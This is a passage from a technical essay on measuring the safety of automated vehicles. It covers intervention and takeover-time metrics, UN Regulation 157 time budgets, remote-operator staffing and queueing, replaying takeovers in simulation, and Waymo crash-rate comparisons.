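The difference is large at motorway speed. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit a broken-down van. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 93 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.8 seconds at full speed. The driver therefore has to start braking within 4.2 seconds. If she starts after 5.5 seconds, she passes a test based on the seven-second figure but hits the van unless she can steer around it, so the formula should use 4.2 seconds as the time budget.

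Even with the right budget, the formula counts a scraped cone and a fatal crash equally. It also leaves out other road users, who may get out of the way when the driver intervenes late.

### Needed and logged interventions

A company can't simply use its logged MTBI as $M$. Suppose a car needs 100 interventions in 1,000 hours. An attentive driver makes 95 in time and five too late, and takes over another 100 times as a precaution. The log shows 200 interventions, an MTBI of five hours. Dividing that by the 5 per cent miss rate gives one miss every 100 hours, but the driver actually misses one every 200 hours.

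An inattentive driver causes the opposite error. If she never takes over as a precaution and fails to respond to 30 of the 100 problems, the log shows 70 interventions and an MTBI of about 14 hours. The car looks nearly three times as good as with the attentive driver, but she misses a necessary intervention every 33 hours.

To estimate $M$, engineers could use the recording of each intervention to simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. They would also need to search the uneventful recordings for problems the driver missed that happened to cause no harm.

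Counting misses directly would avoid some of this work, but a company would have to drive each version of the car for about 86,000 hours to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one miss every 200 hours and one every 167. Experiments are a quicker but less precise way to estimate $p$. If 2 of 40 drivers respond too late, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.6 to 17 per cent. For a car that needs an intervention every 10 hours, the mean time between misses could then be from 59 to about 1,600 hours.

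Close calls can provide more data. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) distinguishes "lagging" metrics, which record accidents and injuries, from "leading" metrics, which record safety-relevant events that led to neither. Cosmin-Spanoche argues that safety metrics for automated trucks usually focus on the automation, but that to inform design they must also cover how people interact with it. The thesis proposes metrics for control transitions, alerts, incidents, fallback and trust. One leading metric that follows from the formula is the share of takeovers with less than a second to spare, which should start to rise before misses become common.

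### Four combinations of MTBI and MTTI

Whether an MTTI is long depends on the time budget, which is how much warning the car gives. Four seconds is short if the car gives ten seconds' warning, and long if it gives three. Each combination of MTBI and MTTI suggests a different design. These links are inferred from the definitions of the metrics, although regulators already have rules for several of the designs.

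If both times are short, the driver has to act often and usually does so in time, as with a lane-centring system that needs a correction every few minutes. The best design probably has her share control constantly, because frequent corrections keep her ready for the next one. Similarly, United Nations Regulation 171 keeps the driver fully responsible for control while she uses a driver-assistance system, because designers do not build these systems to handle every situation. If engineers improve the system until it needs a correction only every few hours, the driver may stop paying attention, although her legal duty hasn't changed.

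A short MTBI with a long MTTI is the most dangerous combination. If a driver has to intervene every ten minutes and 30 per cent of her responses are too late, she responds too late about once every half hour. Earlier warnings can help if the car can predict when she will have to take over, for example because its map shows roadworks ahead. If most failures are silent, the car can't warn her, so the carmaker should restrict the system to roads where it makes fewer mistakes.

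If a car has a long MTBI and a short MTTI, most drivers respond promptly to the few requests they get. But a request may come when the driver is asleep or unwell, and after months without one she may not recognise it. The car should therefore be able to stop safely without her. China will require this of new Level 3 models from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Under the new standard, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the person meant to take over does not.

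When both times are long, as with a passenger asleep in the back of a taxi, the design shouldn't rely on the driver at all. Accordingly, European Union rules don't require driver-availability monitoring in fully automated vehicles. But a long MTBI alone doesn't justify removing the driver. If a taxi runs ten hours a day and needs help every 1,000 hours on average, with nobody there to give it, it will have a missed intervention about every 100 days. The carmaker has to make the car handle those cases itself, even if they are rare.

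### What each design change affects

Most design changes act mainly on one part of the calculation:

| Design change | Main effect | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better automation | Longer $M$ | Drivers may pay less attention, which raises $p$ |
| Narrower operating conditions | Longer $M$, and a larger time budget if the top speed is lower | More handovers where the permitted conditions end |
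| Earlier requests | Larger time budget, so lower $p$ | More requests that turn out to be unnecessary |
| Clearer alerts | Faster responses, so lower $p$ | No help with silent failures |
| Driver monitoring | Fewer very slow responses, so lower $p$ | A camera can't tell whether the driver understands the traffic |
| Automatic safe stop | Less harm when the driver is late | Another vehicle may hit the stopped car |

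The table gives a sense of their relative sizes for the older drivers from an earlier example, who averaged 4.33 seconds. It assumes that these drivers' times follow the lognormal curve used there, that the car needs them every 10 hours, and that they have seven seconds to respond. Papadimitriou and colleagues summarise research on how much various factors speed up or slow down a takeover on average, and the table applies those averages to this group.

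| Change | Late responses | Mean time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 120 h |
| Car needs the driver half as often | 8.3% | 240 h |
| Driver has taken over once before (1.00 s faster) | 4.4% | 230 h |
| Request uses sound or vibration (1.41 s faster) | 3.3% | 300 h |
| Request comes 3 s earlier (driver takes 0.81 s longer) | 2.0% | 500 h |
| Driver is using a handheld device (1.33 s slower) | 19% | 52 h |

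In this example, three seconds of extra warning helps more than halving the number of needed interventions, even though drivers use up some of the extra time. Using a handheld device more than cancels the benefit of halving that number. These figures assume that each change affects all drivers equally and that the original request was only visual. The slowest drivers might benefit more or less than the average, so the changes could rank differently in a real car.

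Requesting a takeover earlier can make MTBI look worse, because the car has to ask before it knows whether the problem will go away. Suppose the car gives three more seconds of warning, and half of its requests now concern problems that would have cleared up without the driver. It then asks the driver to take over every five hours instead of every ten, which halves its MTBI, but its missed interventions fall from one every 120 hours to one every 500. Engineers judged by MTBI alone would have a reason to reject this change.

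Halving a car's speed can triple the driver's time budget. In the example of the broken-down van, the car detects the van 233 metres away. At 120 km/h, the driver has 4.2 seconds to start braking, but at 60 km/h she has 12.6 seconds, because the car approaches more slowly and needs less distance to stop.

If the car stops automatically when its driver responds late, the mean time between harmful misses becomes $M/(pq)$, where $q$ is the probability that the stop fails to prevent harm or causes harm itself. For the car that needs its driver every 10 hours and gets a late response 5 per cent of the time, a stop that goes wrong once in 50 attempts would raise this time from 200 to 10,000 hours.

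However, this only works if the car detects that it needs help. If the same car also had a silent failure every 100 hours, and its driver missed 20 per cent of them, those failures alone would cause a miss every 500 hours. Improving the automatic stop would then make almost no difference. The engineers should instead work on helping the car detect its own mistakes.

### Time budgets in regulation

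*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already combines several of these design changes. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation's general rule is that a takeover request, which it calls a "transition demand", must leave enough time for a safe return to manual driving. It does not say how many seconds are enough, but it does set limits on what the car does while it waits:

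| Time since the request began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car keeps driving, and its own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving |
| 4 s at the latest | The car makes the request more insistent |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights |
| About 19 s at the earliest, from 130 km/h | The car comes to a standstill |

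The last row assumes that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre. The car travels about 520 metres between the request and stopping. The driver can still take over while it is slowing down. If the car can change lanes by itself, it should look for the safest place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it may stop in its own lane.

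The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait before it stops relying on the driver, but danger may arrive sooner. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to be able to stop before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a truck, the car makes the request when it detects the problem, which may leave much less time. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, and it may no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements.

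Ten seconds is more than three times the 2.72-second average from experiments, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough to take over comfortably. But a few people take longer than ten seconds, including Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver, who took 25.7 seconds, and about 1.2 per cent of the older drivers modelled above.

Under Regulation 157, those late responses should lead to an automatic stop instead of a crash. This makes the wide spread of human response times much less dangerous, but the stops could still be a problem. If a car needed one of those drivers to take over every 10 hours, it would begin an automatic stop about every 835 hours. A fleet of 10,000 such cars, each using the system for an hour a day, would begin about 12 stops a day, some of them in a live motorway lane.

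The regulation also tries to prevent long delays by requiring the car to monitor the driver. The car must issue a takeover request if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. It must also warn her immediately if it hasn't detected at least two separate signs that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

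These limits can add up to a long delay. Suppose a driver faints just after the car has detected the necessary signs. The car may take 30 seconds to conclude that she is unavailable, warn her for 15 more and then wait at least 10 before starting to stop, a total of 55 seconds. This is acceptable only if the car can drive safely in the meantime. A driver who shows the signs is awake but may still not be ready to take over. She could be blinking normally while using her phone, which the rule on the car's own screens does not cover.

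A broader set of rules may eventually replace Regulation 157. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, and an official expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries that object will not have to apply the new UN regulation, according to a United Nations (2026) notice. A separate proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules.

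The new rules may give carmakers more freedom over time budgets. The law firm Sidley found in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the March 2026 draft had general requirements, such as that the automation must not cause a collision, but no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Regulators amended the fallback provisions before adopting the final version (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the draft is not a reliable guide to how long a car must wait for its driver. If the final rules leave that to the manufacturer, a carmaker that wants its car to wait only six seconds will need evidence of how many drivers take longer to respond, how often the car will need a driver to take over, and how often its automatic stop goes wrong.

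## How many vehicles can one remote operator support?

A slow response from a remote operator usually delays a car before it endangers anyone. A robotaxi that finds a street closed can stop and ask for help. If the operator answers after two minutes instead of ten seconds, the passenger is late, but the car hasn't crashed. Because cars can wait, one operator can support several of them. The number depends on how often each car asks for help and how long the operator spends on each request.

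Waiting for an operator can cause harm. Another vehicle can run into a car that has stopped in a live lane, and a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The truck would still have to find somewhere to go.

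### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026 Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Six (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) replied that these staff advise the car but do not drive it. At Motional, for example, a car facing a blocked pick-up area stops and proposes a plan. The remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car follows the suggestion only if it judges the manoeuvre safe.

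According to Tesla's letter, its operators can drive the car themselves as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less and then cannot exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

An operator who only gives advice does not take over any of the driving, so advice is not strictly an intervention. For a team that gives advice, the counterpart of MTBI is the average driving time between requests for help, and that of MTTI is the average time from a request to a useful answer.

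A delay in the data link also matters more when the operator is driving the car than when the operator is only giving it advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. For a stationary car waiting for advice, the same delay is trivial compared with the seconds a person needs to look at the scene. The companies reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.

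Incorrect advice from a remote assistant can be more dangerous than slow advice. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe suggestions, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points to an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A shorter response time would not have prevented this mistake, and it might make such mistakes more likely if assistants feel pressed to answer before they understand the scene.

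### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before there were robotaxis. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work happens in the operator's head and is hard to time.) Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once:

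$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

If a car drives for 30 minutes between requests (the neglect time) and each request takes the operator two minutes (the interaction time), fan-out is (30 + 2) / 2 = 16 cars. The operator is always helping one car while the other 15 drive, so she never gets a break. Either doubling the neglect time to an hour or halving the interaction time to one minute would raise the maximum to 31 cars.

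Neglect time resembles MTBI, but it ends when the robot stops performing well, whether or not anyone steps in. People often step in earlier. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck, and found that this overestimated how long users left them alone. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring "activity time", which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or the user gives it another command.

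They then tested the idea in a series of races with cash prizes. In groups of eight, people guided simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could manage, and they measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
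| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The best robots' fan-out nearly doubled in the easier maze, although neither the robots nor the controls had changed. A ratio of vehicles to operators that works on wide suburban streets may therefore be too high downtown. The controls also affected fan-out. When the researchers lowered the screen resolution, so that people had to scroll around the harder maze, the best robots' fan-out fell from 5.1 to 4.0.

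Speed can also distort the measure. Slowing the simplest robots to a third of their top speed raised their fan-out from 0.9 to 2.5, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robotaxi company could also improve its ratio by slowing its cars, without improving its software, so time between requests should be reported with a distance figure, as should MTBI.

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but it probably grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to decide which robot to help first and then work out what it was doing. In one of the races, the effort per interaction, calculated from other measurements, was about 40 per cent higher when people kept 4.4 robots moving than when they kept 1.6. If the extra cars raised interaction time from 2 to 2.5 minutes in the earlier example, the maximum would drop from 16 cars to 13.

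### Understanding the scene

An operator who answers a request has not been watching the road, so they spend part of every interaction finding out what is happening, which researchers call acquiring situation awareness. Like the viewers of Lu's motorway clips, the operator needs several seconds to work out where the other cars are.

Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator interventions in autonomous off-road driving*, compared two field trials of a semi-autonomous vehicle, one in arid terrain and one in wooded terrain. They recorded why and how operators intervened, how long the interventions took and whether they worked. They separately examined how long operators took to gain situation awareness.

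Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used intervention times and situation-awareness times to estimate how many such vehicles one person could control. She concluded that one operator could feasibly control two vehicles in both terrains. An operator could also control one vehicle while doing another job, but only some jobs would be suitable, and keeping the operator informed about the vehicle would be a problem.

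These were off-road vehicles from 2004, so the ratio of two to 16 is weak evidence about today's robotaxis. The method is still useful because it separates two parts of interaction time that designers can shorten in different ways. If an operator spends 90 seconds of a two-minute interaction understanding the scene and 30 choosing a path, a display that halves the first part cuts the total to 75 seconds. Maximum fan-out then rises from 16 to 25, with no change in how the car drives.

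### When several cars ask at once

One operator can support the maximum of 16 cars only if each car requests help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Real requests overlap, so some cars have to wait.

A simple queueing model can be used to calculate how long cars wait for help. Each car still drives for an average of 30 minutes before it asks for help, and each request takes an average of two minutes, but both times now vary randomly, following exponential distributions. One operator takes the requests in order. The average wait includes requests the operator answers immediately.

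| Cars per operator | Operator's time spent helping | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 19% | 25 s |
| 8 | 48% | 42% | 1 min 17 s |
| 12 | 69% | 64% | 2 min 46 s |
| 16 | 86% | 82% | 5 min 25 s |

With 16 cars, about three are stationary at any moment, either waiting or getting help. To keep the average wait under a minute, the company could give this operator at most six cars, less than half the theoretical maximum. She would then be helping for only 37 per cent of her shift, but her idle time keeps the queue short.

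If ten operators share one queue of requests from 120 cars, each still supports 12 cars on average, but the average wait drops from 2 minutes 46 seconds to about 11 seconds. The wait is shorter because a car no longer has to wait for its own operator while another operator is idle.

But a shared queue does little for requests that have the same cause. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights and all 120 cars ask for help at once, the last ones wait about 22 minutes, as they would with separate operators. The power cut that stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco shows the risk is real. Zoox says in its letter that it watches its operators' workload in real time and can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. The last option prevents new requests but doesn't help the cars already waiting.

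### Waymo's 70 people and 3,000 cars

The best-known real-world ratio comes from Waymo's post *Advice, not control* (February 17, 2026). Waymo says it has about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, sent the same day, the system assigns each car's request to a free agent with the right certification, who then returns to a general pool rather than watching a particular car. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialised team handles collisions, the police and towing. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half in each country, although the specialised team is entirely in the United States.

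Waymo says only that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average to arrive after a request, including the time spent sending the data and the agent's thinking time. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

With 3,000 cars and 70 agents, there are about 43 cars per agent, but not all the cars are on the road at once. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an assumed average of 20 mph, roughly 1,200 cars would be driving at any moment, or 17 per agent.

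Even the number of moving cars doesn't reveal how often they need help. If $n$ is the number of moving cars per agent, $s$ the agent's time per request and $u$ the share of the agent's time spent on requests, then

$$\text{driving time between requests} = \frac{n\,s}{u}$$

Waymo's ratio of 17 cars per agent is compatible with very different rates of requests for help. If a request takes ten seconds and agents are busy half the time, each car would request help about every six minutes. If a request takes a minute and agents are busy a tenth of the time, each car would request help about every three hours. The 70 agents also include the people handling collisions and towing, and presumably some spare capacity for busy periods.

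A request rate would still not be an MTBI, because not every request means that the car needs an agent's help with driving. Some requests are about other matters, such as whether a passenger has left a bag behind, and cars resolve others themselves before the agent answers. If cars resolved 90 per cent of their requests alone, a car that sent one every six minutes would receive advice only once an hour.

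All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help. His office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests isn't material to understanding how well the system performs, and it treats the data as a trade secret. Waymo has a point, since a cautious car may ask a question when it could safely have carried on, but that is a reason to publish a narrower figure, such as how often a car could not continue without an answer. The company says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but outsiders can't check this.

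Motional released one figure, the share of its remote interactions that helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. The drop suggests the cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but a share of interactions doesn't show whether they need less help overall.

### Choosing a ratio and checking it

*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report by the US research organisation MITRE, recommends choosing a ratio of staff to vehicles that suits the operation and adjusting it as conditions change. The report draws on visits to the control centres of self-driving companies and on research into similar centres in other fields, including healthcare and aviation. A company can set the ratio from the bottom up, by measuring the workload of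 each task, or from the top down, by checking whether the whole system performs acceptably.

The queueing table is a bottom-up calculation that would not account for fatigue, a confusing display or a storm that makes every request harder, so a company should also monitor what happens to its vehicles. MITRE's "assignment-based" and "queue-based" allocation of requests appear to match the separate and shared arrangements above.

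Rudin and colleagues are more cautious than the companies and want them to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. The school bus incident supports that position, because the car could drive without help but still followed bad advice.

One proposal lists ten measures for a control centre. The closest to MTTI is the response time for stopped vehicles. Others count how often the company had to recover a vehicle, a car was forced into a minimal risk manoeuvre, or a collision involved remote assistance. The list also covers disruption to emergency services, repeated incidents, and downtime of the centre and the fleet. The last two measure how long the centre takes to set up an "avoidance area", where it tells its cars not to go, and how often cars enter one anyway.

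Most of these measures track effects of staffing that can't be seen from a staffing ratio alone. If a company cut its staff by a third and neither response times nor recoveries got worse, it probably had more staff than it needed. But none of the ten measures is the rate at which cars request help. A company could halve its response time by hiring more people while its cars needed as much help as before, so outsiders would also need the request rate to tell better staffing from better driving.

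## Does a longer MTBI mean a more reliable car?

If a car's routes, safety drivers and rules for counting interventions stay the same, a longer MTBI is good evidence that the car has improved. It is much weaker evidence that one company's car is more reliable than another's, and it can't show that a car would be safe with nobody ready to take over.

MTBI also depends on the driver, where the car drives and what the driver's employer wants from her. A change in any of these can lengthen MTBI even if the software stays the same.

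### Cautious drivers

Suppose a car needs help once every 20 hours. One safety driver also takes over as a precaution every four hours, and another does so every 40 hours. On the same roads, the car's MTBI is 3.3 hours with the first driver and 13.3 hours with the second.

Experience may affect how readily people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels, and to send it a new destination if it got into difficulty. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. The more experienced groups tended to give the robot time to free itself.

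The area the robot covered after the novices stepped in was not significantly different from the area it covered alone, although the novices were about as confident in their decisions as the most experienced group.

Inexperienced safety drivers might therefore log many interventions that experienced ones would not, but the evidence for this is weak. Each mission ended at the first intervention, so the study measured when people stepped in, not how often. Jiang and colleagues also seem to have analysed the 108 missions as independent, although each person did four, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. A car heading for a row of cones also needs a faster intervention than a robot stuck in a tunnel, which can wait ten seconds. An experienced safety driver might even take over earlier than a novice, because she has seen the car make the same mistake before.

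A company that tracks its own car can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the same drivers and instructions, but comparing two companies requires separating necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones.

### Replaying a takeover

Engineers can try to separate takeovers that prevented a collision from those that didn't by using counterfactual simulation. They replay the takeover on a computer, but let the software keep driving, to see whether the car would have hit anything.

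Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, was already doing this in 2015. Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) gives the results Google reported to California. Safety drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons, and Google judged that 13 of those takeovers prevented a contact. In two of the 13 cases, the car would have hit traffic cones, and another driver's recklessness caused three of the cases.

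Eight of the 13 occurred in about 53,000 miles of driving in late 2014, and the other five in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The average distance between them rose from about 6,600 to 74,000 miles, a change far too large to be due to chance. Safety-related takeovers overall did not become rarer from month to month, since 29 of the 69 occurred in the last five months of the 14-month period. Anyone counting only takeovers could have missed most of the improvement.

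*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo later replayed takeovers. Engineers start the simulation with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and feed the recorded sensor data to the software. For published results, they use the software version that was in the car that day. A newer version would look too good, because engineers had already used the same takeovers to improve it.

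They then check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because the other person might have reacted. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a car begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps up the speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay the car does slow down, and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it. The engineers therefore replace that vehicle's recorded movement with a model of how a human driver would brake or swerve. If the vehicles still collide, they estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

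In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers. The simulations found that 29 takeovers had prevented a contact. Schwall and colleagues say that more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements would not have led to a contact. If that share applies to the same miles, there were over 29,000 disengagements, including routine ones.

| What is counted | Number | Average distance between them |
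|---|---|---|
| Disengagements of every kind | Over 29,000 | Under 210 miles |
| Those that prevented a contact | 29 | 210,000 miles |
| Those that prevented a contact severe enough to set off an airbag | 5 | 1.2 million miles |

The distance in the second row is a thousand times the distance in the first, and it is a much better indicator of what the car would have done without a driver. But it relies on Waymo's models, which outsiders can't inspect. Each replay also assumes a single typical response from the other driver, so it can miss crashes that a slower driver might have had. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive.

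Filtering out the unnecessary takeovers also makes MTBI much less convenient, because twenty-nine events in a year are too few to compare one month's software with the next. One compromise is to grade the outcomes instead of sorting them into contact and no contact. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) does this with simulations based on real crashes. An outcome counts as a near-crash if the time to collision falls to half a second or less, and as a minor conflict if it stays between one and two seconds. Grading takeovers this way would give engineers more events to count, while still excluding those where the driver was merely nervous.

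Companies probably still use replays to classify takeovers. Otherwise, California would have had little reason to bar them, in its January 2026 draft, from using simulations to justify not reporting a system failure.

### Missed and late interventions

Replaying takeovers can't reveal problems the driver never noticed, such as the car passing too close to a cyclist while she looks at her phone. Unnoticed problems are why the inattentive driver's car in the earlier example looked nearly three times as good.

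A late intervention looks the same in the log as a successful one. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined the order of events in reports of crashes involving automated cars and found that when a disengagement came before the crash, the collision followed immediately in 68 per cent of cases. The reports cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers are late, but a plain count of interventions would include all of those failures.

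Companies can partly answer this objection by searching the recordings for hard braking, small gaps and broken traffic rules, whether or not anyone took over. This will find many of the hazards the driver missed, but not those the car's sensors also failed to detect. An attentive second observer in the car could catch some of these.

### Easy routes

Easier roads lengthen MTBI, as the earlier example of motorway and city driving showed, and they can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two companies publish these results:

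| | Motorway MTBI | City MTBI | Share of hours on motorways | Published MTBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 h | 2 h | 90% | 13.8 h |
| Company B | 25 h | 3 h | 50% | 5.4 h |

Company A's MTBI is more than twice company B's. But if B had also spent 90 per cent of its time on motorways, its MTBI would have been 14.4 hours, slightly longer than A's. If both had spent half their time on motorways, B's MTBI would have been 5.4 hours and A's 3.8.

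Readers can make this correction themselves if companies publish hours and interventions for each type of road. It won't remove every difference, because one company's "city" may be wide suburban streets and another's may be central San Francisco. The objection is much weaker when one car drives the same loop every week, although conditions can still change, as they did in San Diego when students came back from their holidays.

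### Harmless and serious problems

MTBI gives the same weight to a takeover that avoids hitting a traffic cone as to one that avoids hitting a pedestrian. If an update had eliminated half of the 29,000 disengagements in Waymo's Phoenix data, but none of the five that prevented a serious contact, MTBI would have doubled while the danger stayed about the same.

Fewer harmless errors may be a sign of fewer dangerous ones, because small and large problems often have the same cause. For example, software that brakes for shadows because it misjudges what is on the road may also fail to brake for a person. This link is plausible for some faults, but Google's figures show that takeovers and likely contacts can follow different trends, so a company should check the link in its own data before relying on it. The company can also publish a separate MTBI for each level of severity, although the most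 serious level will have very few events.

### Pressure not to take over

If investors or regulators reward a long MTBI, managers have a reason to discourage takeovers. Asking drivers to justify every intervention, or to "give the car a chance", may be enough to do this, even if nobody tells them to ignore danger.

In the earlier example of the broken-down van, the driver had 4.2 seconds to start braking. If she waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake by itself, she uses nearly half that time. Sometimes the car will brake, and MTBI will become longer. When it doesn't, she will be more likely to hit the van.

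According to Robohub, Google told its drivers to take over whenever anything dangerous was happening on the road, even if the car had done nothing wrong. It then used a simulator to find out whether the car would have handled the situation. Google was right to have drivers protect the public first and engineers decide afterwards whether a takeover counted against the car.

Measuring MTTI alongside MTBI would help expose a company that discouraged its drivers from taking over, because their responses would become slower as interventions became rarer. California's new rules may also reduce the pressure to avoid takeovers, since companies no longer report precautionary ones.

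### What MTBI is good for

The main argument for MTBI is that it gives results quickly. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an update has halved the rate of an event, a company needs to drive the old version far enough to see about 46 of those events, then drive the new version the same distance. The table shows how far that is for three kinds of event. It uses an average speed of 20 mph, the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers given by Smart Cities Dive, and the US death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

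| Event | Average distance between events | Miles needed with each version |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention, at an MTBI of 10 hours | 200 miles | 9,000 |
| Police-reported crash | 246,000 miles | 11 million |
| Death | 92 million miles | 4.2 billion |

Ten test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would cover 9,000 miles in less than a week but would need about 19 years to cover 11 million. For a small company, interventions may be the only frequent measure of how the whole car performs in real traffic. Waymo's fleet drives 11 million miles in under three weeks, so Waymo needs MTBI less. It would still be wrong to rely on crashes to find out whether an update works if supervised testing could have revealed its problems first.

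Most of the objections matter less when a company compares a car with its own earlier versions. If the same trained drivers take the same delivery van around the same route, under the same written rules, a rise in MTBI from two hours to ten probably means the software has improved. The drivers may still have become complacent, so the company should also review some recordings of uneventful drives. The result applies only to that route.

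### Crash rates without a driver

Crash rates in driverless service measure harm directly, and nobody in the car can hide a fault by taking over. Their weakness is the amount of driving they need. The best-known estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. If an automated fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, its chance of covering $m$ miles without a death would be

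$$e^{-1.09\,m/100{,}000{,}000}$$

Setting this to 5 per cent, as for a test with no interventions, gives $m \approx 275$ million miles, the figure from *Certified Control* mentioned earlier. After even one death, a fleet would have to drive further to show that it was safer than human drivers.

Waymo says that its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by July 2026, according to the website Understanding Robots. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. Even the largest fleet has therefore driven barely enough miles to support conclusions about deaths, though it has driven plenty to support conclusions about ordinary crashes.

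#### The evidence on Waymo

The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even small bumps that human drivers often don't report, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

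That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the 95 per cent range for this reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent, not counting any errors in the researchers' judgements.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. Crash rates therefore depend on the route too, even when the comparison is with human drivers in the same city.

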